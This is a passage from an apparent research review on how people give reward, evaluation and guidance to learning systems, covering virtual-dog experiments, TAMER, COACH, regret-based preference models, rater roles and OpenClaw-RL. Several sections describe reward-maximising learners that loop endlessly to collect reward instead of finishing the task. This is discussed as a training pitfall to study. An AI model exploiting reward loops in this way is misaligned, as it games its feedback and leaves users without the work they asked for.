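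Neither model predicted this second pattern. It is even worse for a reward maximiser, because a dog that gets +1 for every step on the path can pace back and forth for ever, for a discounted total reward of 10 at γ = 0.9. It would also confuse a strict action-signalling learner, which would get equally good evidence for going forwards and going backwards. These participants may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or assuming that the dog could already tell path from garden.

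The slider mixed physical rewards with verbal ones, and people might use a biscuit as an incentive but praise as a message. In Experiment 1b, 40 people therefore used a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 used a purely verbal one (from a harsh scolding to strong praise). Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second, and Ho and colleagues found no detectable difference in how the groups used their scales.

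### One dog over several days

Feedback on single steps can't rule out that teachers reward early progress generously and become stricter later. In Experiment 2a, 37 people each trained one dog for eight game days. The dog was scripted to improve whatever they did. It walked the correct route perfectly on days 6 and 7, then took the long loop on day 8.

Participants became less generous, but the loop still earned 0.67 on average, and the 2015 paper reports a net gain from 24 of the 37 participants. Correct steps before the last one still earned about 0.65 each on the final day.

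In Experiment 2b, 41 people had a longer run, with seven perfect days before the loop. Rewards for the intermediate steps fell further, to about 0.43, and the loop's average was 0.19, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.55. Because that interval includes zero, the tested loop no longer reliably earned a net positive reward.

This is the weakest result for the communication hypothesis, since someone designing incentives would also phase out rewards for intermediate steps. Ho and colleagues reply that other loops may have remained, and the arithmetic supports this. The long loop has four rewards and two punishments. If all the rewards are equal, both punishments are equal, and the total cancels exactly, the short loop, with three rewards and one punishment, still gives a net reward. A teacher trying to remove the loops could also have removed them much sooner.

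The simple signalling model doesn't explain the decline either, because a step that was correct on day 2 is still correct on day 12. Teachers may have been judging each step against what the dog could already do, which the section on evaluation discusses.

### Learners that respond to the feedback

Experiment 3 let people teach programs that really learned from them. There were three versions, each with 180 participants divided among six learners.

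Four of the learners maximised reward. Two were model-free and learned which steps to take by trial and error. The other two were model-based and planned routes using a model of the grid. One learner of each kind started with neutral estimates of reward, and the other started with optimistic ones, which assigned high reward to untried steps.

The other two learners were action-signalling. One began with all 2,592 target policies equally likely, where a policy is a choice of move for each of the eight tiles outside the house. The other considered only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile were good, bad or neutral.

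Ho and colleagues first checked with simulated teachers that the task was possible. A teacher who gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path could train all six learners. A teacher who marked each step right or wrong succeeded mainly with the action-signalling pair. Signals therefore mislead a reward maximiser, but well-designed incentives can teach both kinds of learner. (If the incentives are too sparse, with a reward only at the house and punishment only in the garden, an action-signalling learner may lack the information to work out the route.)

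In Experiment 3a, people trained a dog over ten game days of up to ten steps each. The dog took a random step 20% of the time. Experiment 3b removed the random steps, in case they had hidden what the dog had learned. Experiment 3c replaced the dog with a muddy four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet, and participants could only praise or scold him.

In all three versions, people taught all six learners to keep mostly to the path, but only the action-signalling learners consistently went on to finish the task. The reward maximisers tended to stay on the path collecting rewards. Planners were harder to teach than habit learners in all three versions, and optimistic learners were harder to teach than neutral ones in both dog experiments. Planning and optimism normally help a program find the most rewarding behaviour, which in these experiments was to follow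 the loops, so the learners that were better at maximising reward were worse at learning the task.

Participants did not adapt. Their rewards for intermediate steps declined slightly over the days, but no faster for reward maximisers than for action-signalling learners. In 3a, they gave slightly more to the planners than to the habit learners. In 3b, they gave the reward maximisers more for steps near the house, and in 3c there was no detectable difference.

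### Could the teachers just be short-sighted?

The loops show that people don't design incentives for a far-sighted reward maximiser, but it is less clear that they mean their rewards as messages. Participants may have intended the treats as ordinary incentives and failed to foresee the loops. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly create positive reward cycles by mistake, and those people certainly mean their rewards to be maximised.

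Participants may also have thought the dog cared only about the next treat. If γ is close to 0, the two learners behave the same way, and rewarding each correct step is a good incentive scheme. The preference questions are some evidence against this, since most participants thought a dog would accept scoldings now for praise later, but accepting an offered sequence is much easier than planning a six-step detour to get it.

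Experiment 3 is better evidence, because participants kept rewarding the dog even though they could watch it turn back from the house day after day. This rules out teachers who think of reward as an incentive and can spot when incentives go wrong, but not those who never work out why the dog is pacing. Explaining to participants how the dog learns, and then checking whether they change their feedback, would help distinguish those teachers from people who use reward as a message.

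This dispute matters less for building a reward learner than it does for psychology. Whatever the participants had in mind, programs learned from their feedback when they treated it as a judgment of right or wrong, and mostly failed to learn when they added it up.

It is unclear how far the result extends. The nearly 740 participants were all online workers teaching cartoon learners on the same small grid, which the researchers had designed to make loops possible. None of the participants thought they were teaching an AI system. A chatbot trained in the usual way, on single replies, has no later step at which it could collect more reward, so positive reward cycles are a danger mainly for robots, agents that work through many steps, and chatbots trained on whole conversations.

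### What happens when the rewards stop

The 2017 paper gives a different reason to think that social rewards are messages. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys and then leaves the room. If she shared to get praise, she should eventually stop once the praise ends, which psychologists call extinction. If she took the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, she learns nothing new from his absence and can keep sharing.

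Ho and colleagues distinguish two things a girl might learn when her father praises her for sharing. She may conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as lasting friendships, or she may come to enjoy sharing for its own sake, as her father does. A learner that treats praise only as a reward to collect can learn neither.

The two accounts also differ in how widely the learner generalises. If a mother scolds her toddler for climbing on a chair next to the kitchen counter, he may work out that she also doesn't want him to climb on the counter or play with the shiny knife on it. A reward maximiser with no other knowledge would learn only that climbing on the chair is unpleasant.

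The evidence they cite is mostly circumstantial. In a 2011 study by Cooke and colleagues, children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards ended, they were still eating more of it than children who had only been offered the vegetable. This is consistent with the children having adopted a taste for it, but they may simply have got used to it by eating more of it.

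Ho and colleagues also cite research on animals. Biologists had predicted that many species would teach their young by reward and punishment, but have found little evidence of it. In one study of macaques, mothers puckered their lips to encourage infants to walk towards them, and the encouraged infants walked significantly more in only one week out of twelve. The rarity of such teaching would make sense if it requires a pupil who can work out what the reward is about. Ho and colleagues concede that it may instead be hard to observe.

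People training a program often stop giving feedback once it has learned the task, and a program that maximises feedback may then unlearn it. Programs that maximise only immediate reward avoid the loops, as the arithmetic for Fido would predict. But according to the 2019 paper, this also prevents them from generalising usefully to later actions.

### Punishment as a message

If feedback is communication, a punishment shouldn't have to hurt to work. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, as long as it communicates. In some situations, people preferred the harmless one. They also looked for the message in a punishment, and expected its effect to depend on how easily the recipient could infer what it was for.

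These experiments largely measured what people expect punishment to do, rather than its actual effects. The study by Mott and Solomon (2025) has the same limitation. It compared punishments aimed at an action with punishments aimed at the person, and described recipients who had mistaken one for the other. Participants predicted that these recipients would act on the kind of punishment they believed they had received, whatever kind it really was. This shows that laypeople hold a communicative theory of punishment, but the theory could be wrong.

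A message can also fail if the audience distrusts the sender. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) told 358 participants about authorities in invented societies who punished unfamiliar acts. A punishment made the act seem considerably more wrong when participants believed that the authority cared about justice, but changed their opinion of the act much less when they believed it didn't particularly care. The review *Punishment* (2019) suggests that something similar may explain why players in economic games often don't cooperate more after being punished. They may see the punisher as a competitor trying to get ahead.

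One experiment comes closer to testing whether punishment is only a message. If it is, people who can express themselves another way should have little need to punish. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (2023) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma game, in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. Some players could tell their partner how they felt before deciding whether to punish. They punished betrayal less than players who couldn't, but still punished it often. An expression of anger may not convey everything a punishment does, so the remaining punishment need not all be incentive or revenge. Still, it is hard to explain if people punish only to communicate their feelings.

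Ho and colleagues accept that a reward can be both an incentive and a message. A teacher could use a shock to mean "correct" and a biscuit to mean "wrong", but hardly anyone would find that natural, which suggests that rewards aren't just arbitrary signs. A biscuit probably works as a sign of approval partly because dogs like biscuits.

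## Evaluation: what a rating judges, against what baseline and for whom

Even if a rater clicks only to evaluate, and not to guide, encourage or express an expectation, the click doesn't show exactly what the rater judged, what they compared it with, or whose standards they applied.

### An action, its consequences or its outcome

Someone pays $2 for a lottery ticket and wins $1,000. A friend asked to rate the purchase could reasonably judge its immediate effect, which was to lose $2. The friend could also judge the decision, which was poor because tickets pay back less than they cost on average, or the outcome, which was excellent.

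A rating can judge an action's immediate effect, its expected long-term value or its actual outcome, and reinforcement learning has a separate quantity for each. The immediate effect is the reward for that step. The action value, written Q^π(s, a) for action a in state s, adds the rewards the learner can expect later if it keeps following its present policy π. The outcome is the reward the learner actually collects, which depends partly on luck. For example, a tenant can rate a chatbot's letter to a landlord as soon as it appears, or wait to see whether the landlord returns the deposit. A good rating given after the deposit is returned may credit a letter the landlord never read.

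W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a well-known method for learning from live ratings, in 2009. A person watches a program act and presses buttons for good and bad. The program learns to predict what feedback each action would get in each state, then picks the action with the highest prediction. Because it doesn't add up future feedback, it avoids positive reward cycles, in which a program repeats a loop of actions to keep collecting positive feedback.

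Ignoring the future makes sense if the trainer has already considered it. A trainer who rewards a robot for turning towards the door presumably does so because the robot needs to go there. Adding the rewards for later steps would count that benefit twice. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) therefore point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that TAMER's feedback can be read as examples of Q*, the action value under the best possible policy.

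It can even be unclear which action the person judged. People react about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after an action, and a robot that decides every 33 milliseconds makes about 18 decisions within that window. TAMER handles this by dividing the feedback among the recent actions.

A harder problem is that TAMER is built on the assumption that an action earns the same feedback however well the learner usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a case where this assumption fails. They trained a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a strong signal. They then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove forward after the trainer gave it a single reward.

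The trainer meant the single reward as "yes, still right", but TAMER treated it as a new, lower measurement of how good staying was. If TAMER's estimate was 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward, a reward of 1 could pull the estimate for staying below the one for driving forward.

### Better than usual

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people judge an action against what the learner normally does. The quantity that fits this is the advantage:

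A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

V^π(s) is the total reward the learner can expect from state s under its current policy, averaged over the actions it might take there. The advantage is positive if the action beats that average and negative if it falls short.

Suppose a chatbot's usual answer to a question is worth 5, and it gives one worth 6. The advantage is 6 − 5 = +1, so the rater approves. After more training, the usual answer is worth 8. If the chatbot then gives the same answer as before, the advantage is 6 − 8 = −2, because the answer is still worth 6 but is now worse than usual.

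Praise for a good answer should also fade as the answer becomes routine. If half the chatbot's answers are worth 8 and half are worth 5, its average is 6.5 and the better answer earns +1.5. Once it gives the better answer nine times in ten, the average is 7.7 and that answer earns only +0.3. This may be why people training virtual dogs gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the dogs improved. But those rewards were still well above zero after seven perfect days, when the advantage of a correct step would have been zero, so the baseline can't be the whole explanation.

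Trainers might also give less feedback because they are tired. To rule this out, MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback for the same behavior changed sign depending on how the learner had behaved before. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it by a needlessly long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant watched one of these dogs make two trips. On the third trip every dog took the "alright" route, and the researchers compared the feedback participants gave for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

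| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse mildly approved of the same step, while the others disapproved. The gap between the first two groups is large, about 1.2 standard deviations if the groups were of equal size. Tiredness can't explain the gap, because everyone had watched the same number of trips.

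The result shows that the baseline changes, but doesn't fit the advantage formula exactly. An "alright" dog that does what it always does has an advantage of zero, yet it got the lowest average score (though not significantly lower than the "good" dog's). Perhaps those participants had expected it to improve by the third trip, or were comparing its route with the shortest one as well as with its past routes.

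MacGlashan and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an ordinary actor-critic method, one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. COACH replaces the critic with a person. After each piece of feedback f, it changes the numbers θ that define its policy by

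Δθ = α × f × ∇_θ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, and α sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. A single reward for staying still can therefore only make staying still more likely.

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH is guaranteed to settle on a policy that no small change would improve. The rater's baseline can be wrong, as long as it is wrong by the same amount for every action in a given state. But the rater must judge how an action will turn out given what this learner would do next, and can only guess this by watching the learner.

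The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned the three simpler ones but not the two that involved combining earlier lessons. This was more a demonstration than a fair comparison, since the trainer was one of COACH's inventors and used the teaching strategies it was designed for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a later version for neural networks that accepted only −1, 0 or 1 as feedback, so a rater could indicate that an answer was worse than usual but not how much worse.

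Pooling ratings from different stages of training can be misleading because the baseline moves. An answer of quality 6 might have received +1 in January, when the baseline was 5, and one of quality 7.5 might have received −0.5 in June, when the baseline was 8. A reward model that takes both ratings literally will learn that the January answer was better.

Comparisons of single replies largely avoid this. Answers worth 6 and 8 score +1 and +3 against a baseline of 5, and −2 and 0 against a baseline of 8. The gap is 2 either way, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons to thumbs-up clicks when the learner is changing quickly.

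### Comparing longer stretches of behaviour

Comparisons become ambiguous again when raters watch two clips of a robot or game character taking several steps. The usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the higher partial return, meaning the sum of the rewards within it. In Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the proposed alternative is regret, which measures how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible decisions:

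regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

V* and Q* are the state and action values under the best possible policy. If actions have predictable results, the sum simplifies to

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in the other it drives two steps further away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a model based on partial return predicts that raters will split 50–50. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With that gap, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that about 98% of raters would choose the first clip, which seems much more realistic.

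Regret also sensibly treats buying a lottery ticket as a poor decision even when the ticket wins, whereas partial return rewards the win. The difference matters because outcomes alone may not reveal whether a gamble is worth taking. Knox and colleagues consider a bet with a 50% chance of losing 10, which is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who always prefers the better outcome will rank winning above not playing, and not playing above losing, in both cases, so a learner could never tell the two bets apart.

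To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers the rules of a delivery game in dollar terms and had them compare pairs of clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average penalty, calculated as for a reward model, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people made. Regret fits better, but both models leave most of what people did unexplained.

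The practical difference was clearest when data was scarce. With between about 18 and 90 preferences, learners that assumed regret reached near-optimal driving more often than learners that assumed partial return. With about 180 or more, both always reached it. But the partial-return learner did worse than random driving without some clips that the researchers had collected purely to help it.

Regret compares behavior with the best possible policy, while COACH's advantage compares it with the learner's current policy. The two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict, because people in the delivery study saw isolated clips and had no learner whose habits they could get used to.

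### Mistaking regret for reward

If people judge by regret, most systems trained on their comparisons of clips have misinterpreted those comparisons. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the learner then estimates the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, and treats it as a reward.

This would be harmless if the estimate were perfect. The best action in every state would score 0 and every other action would score less, so the learner would still choose correctly. It would even learn faster, because each score already accounts for long-term consequences.

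Errors in the estimate cause the trouble. For the van, a step towards the destination should score 0 and a step away −2. Comparisons of clips of equal length determine only the differences between scores, so the learner could equally arrive at 1.5 and −0.5. Driving one step forward and one step back then earns 1 point, and the van can repeat this for ever instead of making its delivery. No rater created this positive reward cycle. If the scores are too low instead, the learner will be too inclined to end the task.

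Such failures were uncommon in Knox and colleagues' simulations. Treating the estimate as a reward performed differently from using it correctly in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids. In 73 of those 75, the researchers could predict which approach would do better from whether the highest total for any loop was positive or negative. They still warn against relying on partial return, because they can't yet say what determines the sign of that total.

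The correct use is also simpler. The learner takes the action with the highest score and doesn't add scores up, so raising every score by 1.5 doesn't change its choice. Chatbot training on single replies already works this way because it gives later rewards no weight. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why the method works so well even though its theory of what raters mean is doubtful.

### Changing the raters instead of the model

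A developer could also keep the algorithm unchanged and ask raters to judge in the way it assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game.

Showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their choices towards whichever number they saw. This shows only that people can be influenced, because nobody has those numbers in real use. Teaching people to calculate one of the quantities also moved their choices towards it, with ten people in each group. When people were taught on the delivery game and then tested on a different game with a spaceship, the training still had an effect for partial return but not for regret. People found regret tiring to calculate. They may also have had less to learn, since untrained participants' choices were already fairly close to those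 regret would predict.

The easiest method was to reword the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved people slightly towards regret, but with nine people per group the shift could have been chance. In a version of the game with random teleporting, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to draw attention to where the van ended up. It significantly shifted people towards regret, which the researchers hadn't intended.

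People trained to judge by partial return applied that standard much more consistently, but the learner that used their choices did comparatively badly. Getting raters to fit a model's assumption about how they judge doesn't help much if the assumption leaves out information the learner needs. The case for training them to judge by regret is better, because that is close to what people do anyway.

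### Whose judgement the rating reports

Even a rater who knows exactly what to judge, and against what baseline, may not know whose standards to apply. That depends on the rater's role. Coyne distinguishes three: an extension of the designers, a source of evidence, or an authority. The evidence can be about a fact or about what a community thinks. An authority's decision counts because of who made it, as a jury's does, even if the designers would have decided differently.

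Each role calls for a different way of running the work:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who tend to agree with the designers | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own answers | Majority label, with disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | See whether raters agree with each other | Majority label is usually enough |
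| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentage |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Don't expect agreement | Whatever is fair, often majority rule |

Coyne finds all three in practice. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to their own preferences, and they favoured raters who agreed with them. In its early work on Claude, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. In jury learning, a method from 2022, developers decide explicitly which groups' views should determine a label, and in what proportion.

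In a disputed item, a user asks how to do a five-day water fast, and the chatbot gives a day-by-day plan with a warning to see a doctor first. Asked "Is this harmful?", six of ten raters say yes.

If the raters stand in for the designers, and company policy allows diet advice with a warning, the right label for the plan is "not harmful". The six raters who labeled it harmful made a mistake, and the company can overrule them. If the question is whether the plan would injure people, the raters' knowledge matters more than how many chose each label. One doctor who points out that eating again after a long fast can be dangerous should outweigh several people who are guessing.

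If the aim is to learn what the public thinks, the answer is "about 60%", and reporting only "yes" would leave out how divided people are. Ten people are also far too few for a reliable estimate, since the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 83%. If the ten are instead a randomly chosen panel whose decisions the company has agreed to accept, a six-to-four vote may decide the question, even if the designers think the panel is wrong.

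### Can a rater have authority?

The authority model is the least familiar of the three, and Coyne answers three objections to it. One is that "authority" may sound too grand a word for people clicking buttons. Coyne replies that it only means they can give others a somewhat binding reason to act, whether or not they are right. That seems fair, though it makes the claim more modest than the term "mini-legislature" suggests.

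Another objection is that a rater who answers "Is this harmful?" is reporting a belief, so the answer can only be evidence. Coyne argues that many cases are so hard, and the instructions so open, that answering is closer to making a decision. This is convincing for "Which reply do you prefer?" but less so for the water fast, where part of the question has a medical answer. Still, some raters do seem to see themselves as decision-makers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgements to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

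The most serious objection is that designers hire the raters, write the questions and decide how to count the answers. Coyne compares this to a government that sets up an independent agency and then doesn't interfere with it. The comparison shows that authority can be delegated, but an agency's authority usually has a basis in law. A company that can drop raters for disagreeing, or ignore a vote it dislikes, hasn't given up any authority. Coyne accepts that the company has to consent to the delegation, and that it seldom does so explicitly. Without that consent, talk of raters' authority can make a company look less responsible for its system than it is.

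### What to ask instead

Some of these roles can be combined. People often accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to be right and because their members were chosen at random. But extension and authority can't be combined, because choosing raters who agree with the designers removes the independence that authority depends on.

Vague instructions combine the roles by accident. InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that this doesn't specify whether they should apply company policy, public standards or their own. Raters will probably interpret the instructions differently, so the reward model will learn from answers to different questions. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

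Coyne proposes splitting broad qualities into parts and running a separate process for each. For the water fast, a developer could ask doctors how likely the plan is to injure someone who follows it, and ask a representative panel whether a chatbot should give adults advice with that much risk. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how to weigh the answers. But when raters answer a single question about harm, each of them already does that weighing privately.

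### When the answer changes with the wording

All of this assumes that a rater has a settled judgement to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often don't. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, a rater gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

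Ghafouri and colleagues take the ratings of the greeting as a sign that the person had no real opinion about it. They may be right, but a moving baseline could produce the same pattern, since a bland greeting may look fine after several poor replies and weak after good ones. The reactor scores are harder to justify, because harm shouldn't depend on what came before.

Extreme cases like these were a minority. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 71% of the repeat ratings were within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale, and 17% differed by more than 30. Three pairs are limited evidence about RLHF in general. More consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

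Whether a developer should remove raters who contradict themselves depends on the raters' role. If their ratings serve as evidence about facts, discounting the inconsistent raters is reasonable. If the raters are a panel with authority, removing the inconsistent ones takes away votes, mostly from the side that sees less harm. Ghafouri and colleagues also haven't shown that removing them produces a better reward model.

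Not all disagreement is noise. The harm ratings come from *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of American raters which found that predictions tailored to individuals were more accurate than a single consensus prediction, which would be hard to achieve if people were answering at random. A six–four split on the water fast could reflect lasting differences of opinion, unstable answers, or both. An easy way to start to find out would be to ask the same ten people the same question a week later, in slightly different words.

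## Guidance: feedback about what to do next

A teacher often cares more about the learner's next step than about the last one. If people can only send ratings, many will use them to show the learner what to do next.

### Rewarding a bowl that Sophie hasn't touched

Clear evidence of this comes from Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which people teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people play it. Sophie works with flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, and the kitchen can be in about 10,000 different states. Players could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1 at any moment during the game, but they had no way to tell her what to do. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone afterwards.

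Players could also click on an object as they sent a reward. According to the instructions, this told Sophie that the reward was about that object. But the click did not affect her learning, and the researchers recorded it only to find out what players were trying to communicate.

For 8 of the 18 players, fewer than half of the clicks were on the object Sophie had just used, which is where players would have clicked if they had used rewards purely as evaluation. The researchers then looked at moments when Sophie faced the shelf and the bowl and tray sat on it, empty. She had done nothing useful with either object yet, so a reward for one of them is hard to explain as praise, but 15 of the 18 players gave such rewards. Many explained in interviews that they had been showing Sophie which object to use next.

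Thomaz and colleagues argue that a reward for the empty bowl or tray could only be guidance. This claim is slightly too strong, because a player might have been pleased that Sophie had turned towards the shelf. Some players also told the interviewers they never understood what the object clicks did. But the interviews mostly support the researchers' reading. Players also clicked on objects less as the session went on, and many said clicking on them didn't seem to work.

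### Why the learner credits the wrong action

Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that updates its estimate of an action's value, Q(s, a), after each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. Sophie's learning rate α was 0.3 and discount factor γ was 0.75.

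Suppose all the estimates are still 0 and Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf. The player clicks on the empty bowl and sends +1, meaning "take this". The estimate for putting down the spoon rises to 0.3, while the one for picking up the bowl stays at 0. Sophie favours the actions with the highest estimates, so the next time she is in that position she will put down the spoon again.

The mistake does no harm when Sophie's last action happened to prepare for the right next one, as when she has just turned to face the bowl. But the formula can't credit the action the player has in mind, because Sophie hasn't taken it yet. Dividing each reward among recent actions, as TAMER does, doesn't solve this.

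All but one of the players managed to teach Sophie the task, so these misreadings weren't fatal.

### A separate button for guidance

In the doctoral thesis *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) gave players a second mouse button. The left button still sent a reward. Clicking on an object with the right button meant "pay attention to this". Sophie now waited 1.5 seconds for guidance before each action. If the player had right-clicked the bowl, for example, she chose at random among the actions that involved the bowl. Otherwise she chose in the usual way. Only the rewards changed her estimates.

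This is close to what guidance should do. The right button influenced what Sophie tried next without changing the value assigned to her last action, and the player could judge the new action after Sophie took it.

Thomaz first trained ten copies of Sophie on a simplified task with each version of the game, then compared two groups of ordinary players. An attempt failed if Sophie did something disastrous, such as putting the eggs in the oven.

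| Measure | Change with guidance, Thomaz as trainer | Change with guidance, ordinary players |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | −30% | −49% |
| Actions needed | −39% | −55% |
| Failed attempts | −48% | −38% |
| Failures before the first success | −45% | −41% |
| Different states visited | −40% | −50% |

Some gain was to be expected, because the second button let players send more information. The button may also have helped by keeping guidance out of the reward channel. Thomaz's own sessions followed a strict rule of one reward after every action in both versions, so the 39% reduction there must come mainly from the extra information. Ordinary players achieved a larger reduction, which would make sense if they had also stopped sending misleading rewards, but their task was harder and nobody tested this explanation directly.

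Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, a conference paper with the same main title as the first study, also reported the improvements. They concluded that designers should study how people want to teach before deciding how a robot should learn. (Players in the first study had also sent far more positive rewards than negative ones, which may have been a form of encouragement.)

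### Guidance in words

Teachers who can write messages don't need a second button to give guidance. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied 104 pairs of people teaching and learning by chat. Each pair played ten rounds, each with a new layout. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes without knowing their values. The teacher could see the values and afterwards sent the learner as many messages as they liked.

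A program sorted the messages into three forms:

| Form | Example | What the learner should update | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | Everything it collected in that round | 63% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | The objects in the top left corner | 6% |
| Descriptive | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Light-blue squares, wherever they are | 34% |

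The shares add up to more than 100% because teachers could use several forms in one round. Imperative and descriptive messages both count as guidance here. In imperative messages, teachers said what the learner should have done, which also told the learner what to do differently. A descriptive message names no action, so the learner has to work one out.

Teachers probably used few imperatives because of the game. A route past several objects is hard to spell out, and "top left" is of little use once the layout has changed. Someone teaching a robot to load a dishwasher would presumably give more instructions. The way teachers changed their feedback over time seems more likely to hold in other tasks. They began mostly with descriptions and moved towards evaluation as the learners improved, but the trend reversed when learners did badly in the sixth round.

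Sumers and colleagues also built programs that learned from these messages. A program first estimates how positive a message is, then divides that value among the features the message refers to. If a learner has collected three pink squares and a yellow circle, and the message is "good job", the program gives some credit to all of them, including the yellow circle, which may have lost points. If the message is "Pink squares are good", it credits only the squares. When the researchers trained their best program on one form of message at a time, it reached 58% of the highest possible score from descriptions, 50% from evaluations and 32% from imperatives. With live human teachers it reached 43%, while human learners reached 44% with the help of a score display that the program didn't have.

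Besides evaluative and instructive feedback, Metz and colleagues recognise descriptive feedback and feedback given with no intention. In their example of a household robot, "use a different cleaner" is an instruction, and "wooden surfaces like this always need a special cleaner" is a description. The robot can generalise more widely from the description because it covers every similar surface in the house, while the instruction may apply only to one table on one afternoon.

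Metz and colleagues call these four intentions exhaustive for people dealing with AI systems, but encouragement and expectation have no obvious place among them. Sumers and colleagues' classification has the same gap. They label "Keep it up excellent" as evaluative, though "keep it up" could equally be guidance or encouragement.

### Training on a user's reply

Chatbot users rarely click on ratings, but they often write another message, and that message may contain a correction. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, describe a way of training the model behind it while people use it. The method has four steps:

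1. The assistant answers and the user replies. A second model, the judge, reads both and gives the answer a score of +1, 0 or −1.
2. The judge decides whether the reply contains a useful correction. "Thanks, looks good" does not. "You should have checked the file first" does, so the judge turns it into a short hint.
3. The system adds the hint to the user's original request. The same model then works out how probable each token (a word or part of a word) of its original answer would have been if it had seen the hint, along with the likeliest alternatives.
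4. Training moves the model's ordinary predictions, made without the hint, towards its predictions with the hint. The score from the first step pushes the whole answer up or down as well.

Researchers call the third and fourth steps self-distillation, because the model with the hint acts as a teacher for the same model without it. For each likely token v, the size and direction of the push depend on

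A_v = w_v × clip(log p_hint(v) − log p(v), −C, C)

where p(v) and p_hint(v) are the probabilities of v without and with the hint. The weight w_v gives more influence to tokens that the model was already likely to use, and the clip keeps the difference between −C and C, so that one surprising token can't dominate.

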